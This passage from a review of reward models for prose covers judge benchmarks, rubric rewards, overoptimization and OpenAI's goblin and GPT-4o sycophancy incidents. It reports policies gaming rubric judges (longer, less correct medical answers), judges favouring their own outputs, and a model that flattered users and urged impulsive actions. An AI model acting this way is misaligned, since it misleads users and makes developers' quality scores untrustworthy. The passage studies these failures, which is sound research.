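| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 71.8% | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion (classifier) | 71.4% | 59.8% | 59.7% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion (generative) | 69.3% | 59.9% | 63.7% |

Most of these scores vary more between benchmarks than between types of scorer. One reason is that upvotes and expert scores measure different tastes, since general readers and trained ones often want different things from prose. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, which are easier to recognise than the originality that WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had to judge.

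The two benchmarks' texts also differ. Amateurs on a forum wrote the LitBench stories, and they probably vary more in skill than the 20 language models that wrote the texts in WritingPreferenceBench. A filter had also removed the worst of the models' texts. LitBench had no such filter for errors, although Fein and colleagues found that grammatical mistakes and incoherence were not the usual reason a story lost a comparison.

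### Stories by people and by machines

Some scorers are biased towards AI-written stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,133 prompts, each with four stories from which the scorer must pick the best. GPT-4o, as a judge, scored 66.3%, while several general-purpose classifiers scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which means they favoured stories the labels rejected.

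Some of the items compare a human story with AI-written ones, and the human story is always labelled as the best. Existing scorers did much worse on these items than on those with only AI stories. In an appendix, *StoryAlign* tests a common method of scoring stories with a language model. The method picked the right story 94% of the time when all four were by AI and 54% when the best was by a person.

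Part of this gap may come from the labels. For the AI stories, Xia and colleagues had four language models rank the candidates. When the models broadly agreed, people only checked the resulting ranking, and they ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A language model may therefore do well on these items just because it ranks stories much as other language models do.

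*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence, as it had people and an LLM judge rate the same stories without knowing who had written them. People found human and AI stories about equally good on nine of 11 measures and slightly favoured the AI stories on the other two. The judge systematically favoured the AI stories, and its scores differed significantly from people's on all 11. This preference may not come from the training that makes models' own writing more predictable, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that such training barely increased models' preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges.

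To correct the bias, Xia and colleagues trained a classifier called StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs. In about 6,000 pairs, readership on a Chinese literary site determined which of two human stories counted as better. In about 30,000, a human story counted as better than an AI rewrite with, for example, a worse ending. In another 10,000 or so, an AI continuation written with access to the human original counted as better than one written without it. A language model labelled the rest, more than half of the total. The better version of StoryReward scored 75.0% on the benchmark and narrowed the gap on human stories.

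That improvement could come from detecting human authorship rather than judging quality, since the human story is always the right answer in the mixed items and the 30,000 rewritten pairs. A second test rules this out because one language model wrote all the stories. People ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and each scorer picked the one it scored highest. Compared with the pick of each of five general-purpose classifiers, StoryReward's pick ranked higher for 68–75% of prompts and lower for 14–26%. Training on stories therefore seems to help a classifier choose between stories, though this test did not include LLM judges.

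Judges are more reliable when they only have to describe a story. Recognising humour is much easier than deciding whether it is welcome in, say, a condolence note. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labelled 100 stories for traits such as completeness, genre and tone. They agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time.

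### What accuracy can measure

All these scores assume that one text in each pair is really better. Suppose instead that some share of readers prefers note A and the rest prefer note B. The best possible scorer would always choose the more popular note. Its accuracy would still depend on how divided readers are, and on how many of them supplied the label:

| Readers who prefer the more popular note | Best accuracy against one reader | Best accuracy against the majority of three |
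|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

If readers split evenly between two texts, even a perfect scorer will agree with them no more often than a coin flip would. An accuracy of 64% could therefore mean that a scorer often misses clear differences in quality, or that readers disagree so much that even a perfect scorer could do little better. The crowdworkers' 56.4% agreement with the LitBench classifier is ambiguous in the same way.

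Benchmark designers reduce the problem by removing close pairs. WritingPreferenceBench does this mainly by requiring a gap of one point, since two of any three annotators must agree on a direction unless some call a tie. Such filters make the labels more trustworthy, but they also remove the texts on which taste differs most. Passing therefore shows that a scorer can recognise what most readers like, but not how it judges a joke that divides them. LitBench's filter is looser. A story with 14 upvotes can beat one with 10, a gap that could easily be luck, so some of its labels are probably wrong even as a record of what the forum liked.

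A better test would collect many readers' votes on each pair and have the scorer predict the split. The loss used to fit the Bradley–Terry model can measure how good the prediction is. If readers divide 60 to 40, a prediction of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for 50% and 0.98 for 90%. Accuracy would rate the 60% and 90% predictions equally, although the second would push a policy strongly towards a text that four readers in ten like less.

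Even where the labels are clear, the more accurate scorer may not be the better reward. Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train story-writing models. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the judges that gave only an answer produced the higher-rated story-writing model in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings came from the same learned model that had supplied the correct verdicts, not from people. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it chose the story from the model trained with an answer-only judge 52.5% of the time, which is too close to half to settle the matter.

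### Learning from written critiques

Choosing the better of two texts is also weak evidence that a scorer judged them well, because a random guess would be right half the time. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a generative model correctly prefers one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but credits its structure, while the human critic objected to historical errors in the other answer. They compared models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset, and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. Training that rewards only the verdict reinforces these flawed critiques along with the sound ones.

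Their remedy is to reward the critique as well. During training, a wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus if the critique's main points sufficiently match those in a human-written one. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs. Compared with training the same 7-billion-parameter model without the bonus, the gains in accuracy on prose were small, at 0.4 points on LitBench, 1.0 on the mostly expert-labelled collection and 2.0 on WritingPreferenceBench.

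Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of what the human critic wrote. A helper model learns from 12,000 human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. It then marks each point in the generative model's critique as matched, missing or incorrect, and computes

score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Missing a point lowers the score less than misstating it. If all of the model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, it is shown which points one attempt missed, but not the right answer, and tries again.

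With this method, a 12-billion-parameter model reached 69.6% on LitBench and 65.2% on the mostly expert-labelled collection, compared with 66.7% and 61.9% when training rewarded only the verdicts. But on LitBench, direct preference optimisation, which uses no critiques, reached 69.3% with the same starting model, and UltraRM, an older classifier, reached 69.8%. The critiques helped more on the second collection, where Li and colleagues' model beat both other methods by at least three points.

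The human critiques in both studies came from HelpSteer3, which covers general requests, so critiques of prose by experienced readers might help more. But those critiques could also be limited by what readers can explain. When business experts wrote down their criteria, the criteria usually made a model worse at predicting the experts' scores, and a reader who loves the joke about cards may give a reason that would justify a bad joke equally well.

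## Writing the criteria down

A critique gives the reasons for a verdict after the reader has reached it. Developers can also write the reasons first, as a list of criteria for a request, called a rubric, and have a language model check each answer against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) replaces the reward model in RLHF with a rubric and an LLM judge, so the policy learns to meet more of the criteria.

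### Who writes the criteria

Experts write some rubrics. Doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a benchmark used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Other rubrics draw on the public's values. In *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected the values behind a crowd's preferences on contested prompts and turned them into rubrics. Scores from these rubrics predicted held-out human rankings.

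Training can require rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts, so language models usually write them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several rubrics for a request and keep the one that best separates a set of sample answers. The model then adds requirements the draft missed and removes shallow ones. Scores from the finished rubrics agreed with scores from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's scores did.

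### A rubric for the condolence note

Suppose a developer writes five weighted criteria for the note to the friend whose father has died. Note A is the warm note and Note B is the formal one. Note C reads: "I am sorry for your loss. Your father was very funny. He always beat me at cards. Contact me if you need help." Note D reads: "Your dad was hilarious, and he thrashed me at cards. Call me any time!" An LLM judge marks whether each note meets each criterion.

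| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses sympathy for the death | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions the father's humour | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the card games | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offers to talk or help | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 50 words | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The usual score is

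score = total weight of the criteria met / total of all positive weights

A criterion can also have a negative weight, which lowers the score if the answer has a certain fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls the weighted sum of the criteria explicit aggregation. It also tested implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

A and C tie at 1.0, although C only repeats the request in flat sentences. The developer could add a criterion such as "sounds as if the writer knew him", but then the judge would need taste, which the rubric was meant to make unnecessary. Graded marks could help a little. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and scales with a description for each level as a compromise between telling answers apart and keeping the scores well calibrated.

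D never acknowledges the death, yet it scores 0.7 and B scores 0.4. B would win only if sympathy had a weight above 6, more than three times the weight for mentioning the father's humour. Choosing that weight means deciding what matters in a condolence note, and two developers could reasonably choose differently.

Developers commonly use GRPO to train on these scores. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The average here is 0.775, so A and C are each 0.225 above it, D is 0.075 below and B is 0.375 below. GRPO usually divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, then makes B and D less probable and A and C more probable, giving A and C equal weight.

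### Why developers use rubrics

A developer who notices that C scored 1.0 can see what the rubric is missing and revise it. An ordinary reward model has no written criteria to inspect, and correcting it would take new preference data and more training.

Changing the text alone can greatly improve a judge's accuracy. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote general instructions for producing criteria and then improved them by automatic search, keeping the edits that best matched human preferences. With the same judge and prompt, the improved instructions raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%.

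Written criteria can also keep a judge on topic. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. One judge without a rubric preferred an answer about armed conflict. The paper's system first wrote down that the answer must address thumb wars, and then chose correctly.

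### Higher scores, worse answers

A policy can raise its rubric score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one in others. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions with the weak judge, the share that all three models judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

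Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the right one. For example, a judge might count "he enjoyed games" as a mention of cards.

A policy can also satisfy the rubric as written and still get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical model with the one trained using the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing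 something. Under 9% depended on avoiding faults or on checking that claims were true.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for separate criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed essential with several easy extras. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Even a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

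After training with these incentives, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors wrote to test whether an answer suits the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

The researchers then grouped the criteria and gave each group a fault to avoid. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in the group and doesn't have the fault. This raised the two scores to 35.0 and 36.8, but answers still suited patients less well than before training. In the condolence note example, one group could cover sympathy, humour and cards, and another could cover the offer and the length. D's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 and B's from 0.4 to 0, but A and C would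 still tie at 1.0.

Language models did the judging in both studies, so neither shows rubric scores rising while people's ratings fall. Doctors wrote the second set of medical criteria, but a model applied them.

The decline also did not extend to writing. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained the same model on writing tasks, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in under 2% of pairs. But the rubric reward may explain little of this improvement. A model that only imitated sample answers from the same dataset scored 63.9 on one writing benchmark and 35.5 on another, against 64.6 and 35.0 for the model trained on rubric scores. With an 8-billion-parameter model, imitation matched rubric training on the first benchmark and beat it by about five points on the second.

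Even when a rubric's total score tracks quality, one aspect of the writing can get worse unnoticed. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics into dimensions and found that scores on some dimensions fell steadily as the total rose. They reduced the problem by comparing answers with each other on each dimension separately.

### When every answer passes

GRPO learns only from score differences within a group, so it learns nothing from a group of notes that all score 1.0. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups from one trained model. Some of those marks were undeserved, because the judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct.

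*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the criteria that every current answer meets. A language model compares the eight answers to find differences in quality that the remaining criteria miss, then writes up to three new criteria. The judge rescores the same answers before the policy learns from them. If every condolence note mentioned the card games, for example, a new criterion might instead penalise notes that only repeat the user's words.

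One test used scripts for short videos. In one group, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested, so a new criterion checked whether the plot made causal sense. One script explained its ghost as a fear of failure but didn't account for the supernatural events, and it scored zero.

GPT-5.4 graded scripts for 596 new requests on 12 fixed measures. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7 out of 100, training with a fixed rubric for each request raised this to 72.0, and replacing criteria raised it to 75.8. Replacements that penalised a flaw worked better than those that rewarded a strength, which averaged 74.0. GPT-5.4 had also written the replacement criteria, which could have biased its grades, but human judges also preferred the new method. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, with three votes per pair, and the majority chose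 the new method in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13. On a general writing benchmark, the gain over a fixed rubric was small, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

### One criterion at a time

A single total score also makes it hard for the policy to learn which change earned the reward. If a story becomes more original but less coherent, the two effects can cancel out in the total. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces the criteria gradually and judges each one separately.

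The policy writes eight stories for a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair on one criterion, and each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every 100 training steps, the developers add a criterion. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. They chose this interval because, in an experiment with single criteria, scores on the chosen criterion kept rising but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps.

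Motwani and colleagues compared this new method with the fixed-rubric method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using each to train the same 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.2 then judged each trained model against the untrained one on a fiction benchmark. With the fixed rubric, the model levelled off within a few hundred steps and won 57.5% of comparisons. With the new method, it kept improving past 1,000 steps and won 73.9%. The new method also made the model's stories less repetitive than before training, while the fixed rubric made them more repetitive and sometimes led the model to insert stray foreign-language characters.

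Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the newly trained model to the untrained one 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs, compared with about 38% if each had independently preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time. They agreed much more often than the trained students did on stories by strong models, probably because the starting model here was small and its faults were easier to see. The annotators did not compare the new method with the fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method is better than the rubric comes only from language models.

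Most of the gain in fiction seems to come from comparing stories in pairs. A model trained with pairwise judging and all the criteria from the start had a 69.6% win rate against the untrained model, while one trained with absolute scores and criteria introduced gradually had a 55.7% win rate. On HealthBench, introducing the criteria gradually mattered more, and absolute scores worked nearly as well as comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give a reliable absolute score when a criterion is easy to verify, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but that absolute scores are less reliable for the quality of a plot.

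### Criteria for a particular comparison

A rubric written before the answers exist can omit the difference that matters between them. Open Rubric System has the judge describe how two answers differ, then write weighted criteria. The judge scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. For notes A and C, the judge might choose "sounds personal" with a weight of 3 and "expresses sympathy" with a weight of 2. If A scores 2 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, the result is (3 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 1.2 in A's favour, whereas the fixed rubric gave a tie.

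In training, the system compares each answer with one drawn at random from the group, and adds points for meeting requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Its accuracy averaged 89.4% on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 84.3% for the best ordinary reward model. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.2% when the judge wrote its criteria from the prompt alone.

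The benefit to a trained policy is less clear. Replacing an ordinary reward model with this system raised a policy's average score from 68.4 to 71.3 on five public benchmarks, none of which involved people reading the policy's prose. More than two thirds of that gain came from one test of how well the policy judges, and the policy's score on a test of emotional understanding fell by a point.

The model that writes the criteria is usually not trained on whether those criteria helped. Xu and colleagues address this with Rubric-ARM, which trains two 8-billion-parameter models on preference pairs. One writes a rubric from the prompt, and the other, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between the answers. Both are rewarded when the choice matches the recorded preference. Training alternates between the two, starting with the judge, because an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer a poor training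 signal. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%. An earlier system that trained its rubric writer and judge separately reached 70.1%.

On WritingPreferenceBench, the test of taste in prose without obvious errors, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%. The small RM-R1 model scored 59.8% in the same comparison. The benchmark's creators had recorded 81.8% for that model in English, a result that now looks doubtful. A policy trained with Rubric-ARM scored at most 39.3 on an automatically graded creative-writing benchmark, compared with 38.8 for *Rubrics as Rewards*. No human readers judged the policy's writing.

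### Judges with the same tastes as the policy

A language model acting as a judge can favour its own work even when the criteria are explicit. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on code, where running the program shows whether it meets each criterion. GPT-5's judgements were correct about 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass faulty code if it had written the code itself. On HealthBench, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalise faults and criteria about communication were especially susceptible. Some judges, however, were harder on their own answers than on other models'. Combining judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

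A judge's bias toward its own answers matters less within a GRPO group, because the same policy wrote every answer and an equal bonus cancels out. A bias toward particular phrases still affects the rewards, because answers that contain more of those phrases score higher. Several judges may share that bias. In *HoWToBench* (2026), five language models' scores for pieces of writing correlated strongly with one another, but the scores from two of the models correlated very poorly with those of human experts.

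*R2-Write* (2026) reports more favourable results. Three human experts reviewed rubric scores for 100 pieces of creative writing and reports, and agreed with the model judges about 90% of the time. But the experts could see the judges' scores and reasons, and accepting a plausible score is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

The judge's ability matters as well as its taste. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li and colleagues developed rubrics from examples of expert human writing and compared the scores of human and model texts. A weak judge could not separate the two in any of three kinds of writing. With strong judges, the human texts outscored the model texts by more when the papers were better written, as they should if the rubrics measure quality. Rubrics developed with one strong judge also worked with another from a different company, so they were not just fitted to one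 model's quirks.

### What a list leaves out

The qualities that separate A from C may be as hard to put into words as the business experts' standards were, and common advice for writing rubrics may make the problem worse. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs a model to avoid vague words such as "good" and "nice", and to prefer objective checks with a clear pass or fail. This makes verdicts more consistent, but it favours criteria like "mentions the card games" over criteria like "sounds warm". A policy trained on such a list would be rewarded for writing note C.

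Criteria can be vaguer when a judge compares answers in pairs, because the judge can often tell which of two notes is warmer without being able to define warmth. The criteria also may not need to be written separately for each prompt. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, one fixed rubric for each type of video did slightly better than a fixed rubric for each request (72.8 against 72.0). Motwani and colleagues' 13 general criteria for HealthBench also improved scores slightly more than criteria written for each conversation. A short list of broad qualities and a capable judge may therefore suit prose better than a long list of checks.

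A general list of criteria still can't determine whether this friend would welcome a joke, but the person asking for the note can, and they can write the answer into a rubric. *iRULER* (2026) is a tool that helps people write and refine their own criteria, which a language model then uses to give feedback on their drafts. In experiments where 48 people revised texts and 36 wrote rubrics, both the texts and the rubrics scored higher than those made with simpler tools. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed well with two human experts' judgements.

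## What training does with an imperfect score

Classifiers, LLM judges and rubrics give scores that correlate only loosely with the quality of prose. A policy trained on such a score learns whatever raises it, and a verbal habit that raises it slightly can be easier to learn than how to write better.

### How a small bias grows

The KL penalty, which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised an answer's probability, determines how much a small difference in score matters. If one answer had a higher reward than another after this penalty, the policy could improve by giving it more probability, which would also raise its penalty until the two were equal. For the ideal policy, then, all answers have the same penalised reward, which gives

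odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The formula also works for a habit that adds the same amount to any answer's score. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's condolence notes call the dead man "a light that never goes out", and that the reward model scores a note 0.3 higher for including the phrase. This slight bias amounts to predicting that 57% of raters prefer the note with the phrase. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e³, or about 20, so it appears in 17% of notes. This happens even if readers are indifferent to the phrase, because training uses only the fitted score.

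Suppose that another 1% of notes contain a well-chosen memory of the father, which readers love, but the reward model adds only 0.1 for it. The table treats the two features separately.

| β | Notes with the stock phrase | Notes with the well-chosen memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 6.9% |
| 0.03 | 99.6% | 22% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, but it may favour the phrase even more than that policy does, because the same words earn the bonus on every prompt, while a well-chosen memory needs different words for each father.

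Ordinary tests of a reward model would probably miss the bias. If 1% of answers contain the phrase, only about 2% of random pairs contain it in one answer and not the other. Even if the reward model ranked all of those pairs wrongly, its accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points.

Answers with the same habit can also get very different scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training makes a habit more common if the average of e^(r/β) is higher among answers with it than among answers without it. When β is small, the highest scores dominate this average. Suppose that notes without a joke all score 0, while 90% of notes with a joke score −0.2 and 10% score 0.5. Jokes then lower the average score by 0.13. With β at 1, training makes jokes slightly rarer, but with β at 0.1 it multiplies their odds by 15, because the policy learns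 to write the kind that scores well. This is welcome if those jokes are good, but it is reward hacking if they only resemble good ones. A cautious trial run, with a high β, could therefore make a habit rarer even though a full run with a lower β would make it more common.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised answers against those models, and used the original model to check whether the answers had improved. The original model's scores rose at first and later fell, even as the scores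 being optimised kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a / (2b), and by twice that distance it is back to zero. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning the last d becomes ln d, so quality declines more gently. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

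Random error alone would not make quality fall. Suppose that a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings this much quality on average:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error has three times the variance of quality, a policy gains a quarter of a point of quality for each point of score, so quality rises slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline needs another cause, such as errors that become larger or more systematic at extreme scores. In prose, a feature that readers like in moderation could cause such errors. One image may improve a condolence note, but a reward model trained on notes with one or two images might still add points for a tenth.

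Later research found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to results from methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policies had other features to exploit.

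The 2022 study did not establish how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The KL limit should grow in step with ln M, so doubling the data justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root curve closely fitted the best gains. For the smallest reward models, a curve proportional to ln M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact square root.

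Each study used a single model to judge true quality, so it measured quality against one fixed standard. When readers disagree, there may be no single point in training where quality peaks, because a mannerism could begin to annoy some readers long before further training stops pleasing those who like it.

### The goblins

A mannerism of this kind spread through several generations of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company first noticed it in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's answers asked colleagues to include both words in a check of verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models mostly used the words in metaphors. OpenAI was not especially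 alarmed at the time, because a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to an optional personality called "Nerdy". Its instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

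The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training also contributed. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI has not published the size of the bonus, but a small one could have been enough to make the words more common if it was consistent.

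OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of the creatures became more common with those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. The formula for the ideal policy would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so training it on prompts with one set of instructions can also change its answers to other prompts.

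Reused outputs probably spread the habit further. Developers often train models to imitate selected answers from earlier models, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too. In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered examples that mentioned them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

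The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training is strong but circumstantial, since OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without that reward. It suggests that a behaviour rewarded in only one context can spread to others, which limits what even an accurate context-aware reward can achieve. A policy rewarded for joking in notes between friends might start joking in letters from hospitals. To prevent this, developers would probably have to include hospital letters in the training, score jokes in them low, and then test the policy in settings that the training left out.

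### Flattery that users liked

Users found the goblins odd, but many liked the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o a year earlier. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

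The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It added that the model's memory of past conversations could make flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

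OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but an invented example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3, while a reward based on users' ratings raises it by 0.5. If the users' reward has a tenth of the total weight, the answer's combined score falls by 0.22, and with β at 0.1 its odds fall to about a ninth of what they were. If the two rewards have equal weight and nothing else changes, the combined score rises by 0.10 and the odds nearly triple.

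OpenAI's tests before the launch did not prevent the mistake. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers are good. The users' response measured whether people liked an answer when they read it, which is a poor guide to whether the advice was good for them.

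Shapira and colleagues looked for the same bias in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed had a higher average score. The researchers then generated ordinary answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates rose, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and rarer on the others.

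They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is likely to share the mistake in the prompt. They did not test this, but thumbs-up ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, which may have made them less inclined to reward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

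β × ln(average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers / average among correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. They proved that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a program that can detect agreement reliably, even when a policy learns to agree by implication. A further difficulty arises with matters of taste. When a user writes "I think this is the best poem I've written", no fact establishes whether praise is flattery, so a developer would first need a trustworthy judgement of the poem.

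### A narrower range of writing

A reward that scores each answer separately also cannot detect repetition across answers. A reader may enjoy a goblin in one answer, and a rater who sees only that answer has no reason to object to it, even if goblins appear in many others.

Slocum and colleagues calculate how strongly RLHF favours one of two answers when people disagree. If the starting model is equally likely to write either, and a share p of raters prefers the first, the ideal policy gives

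odds of the first answer = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

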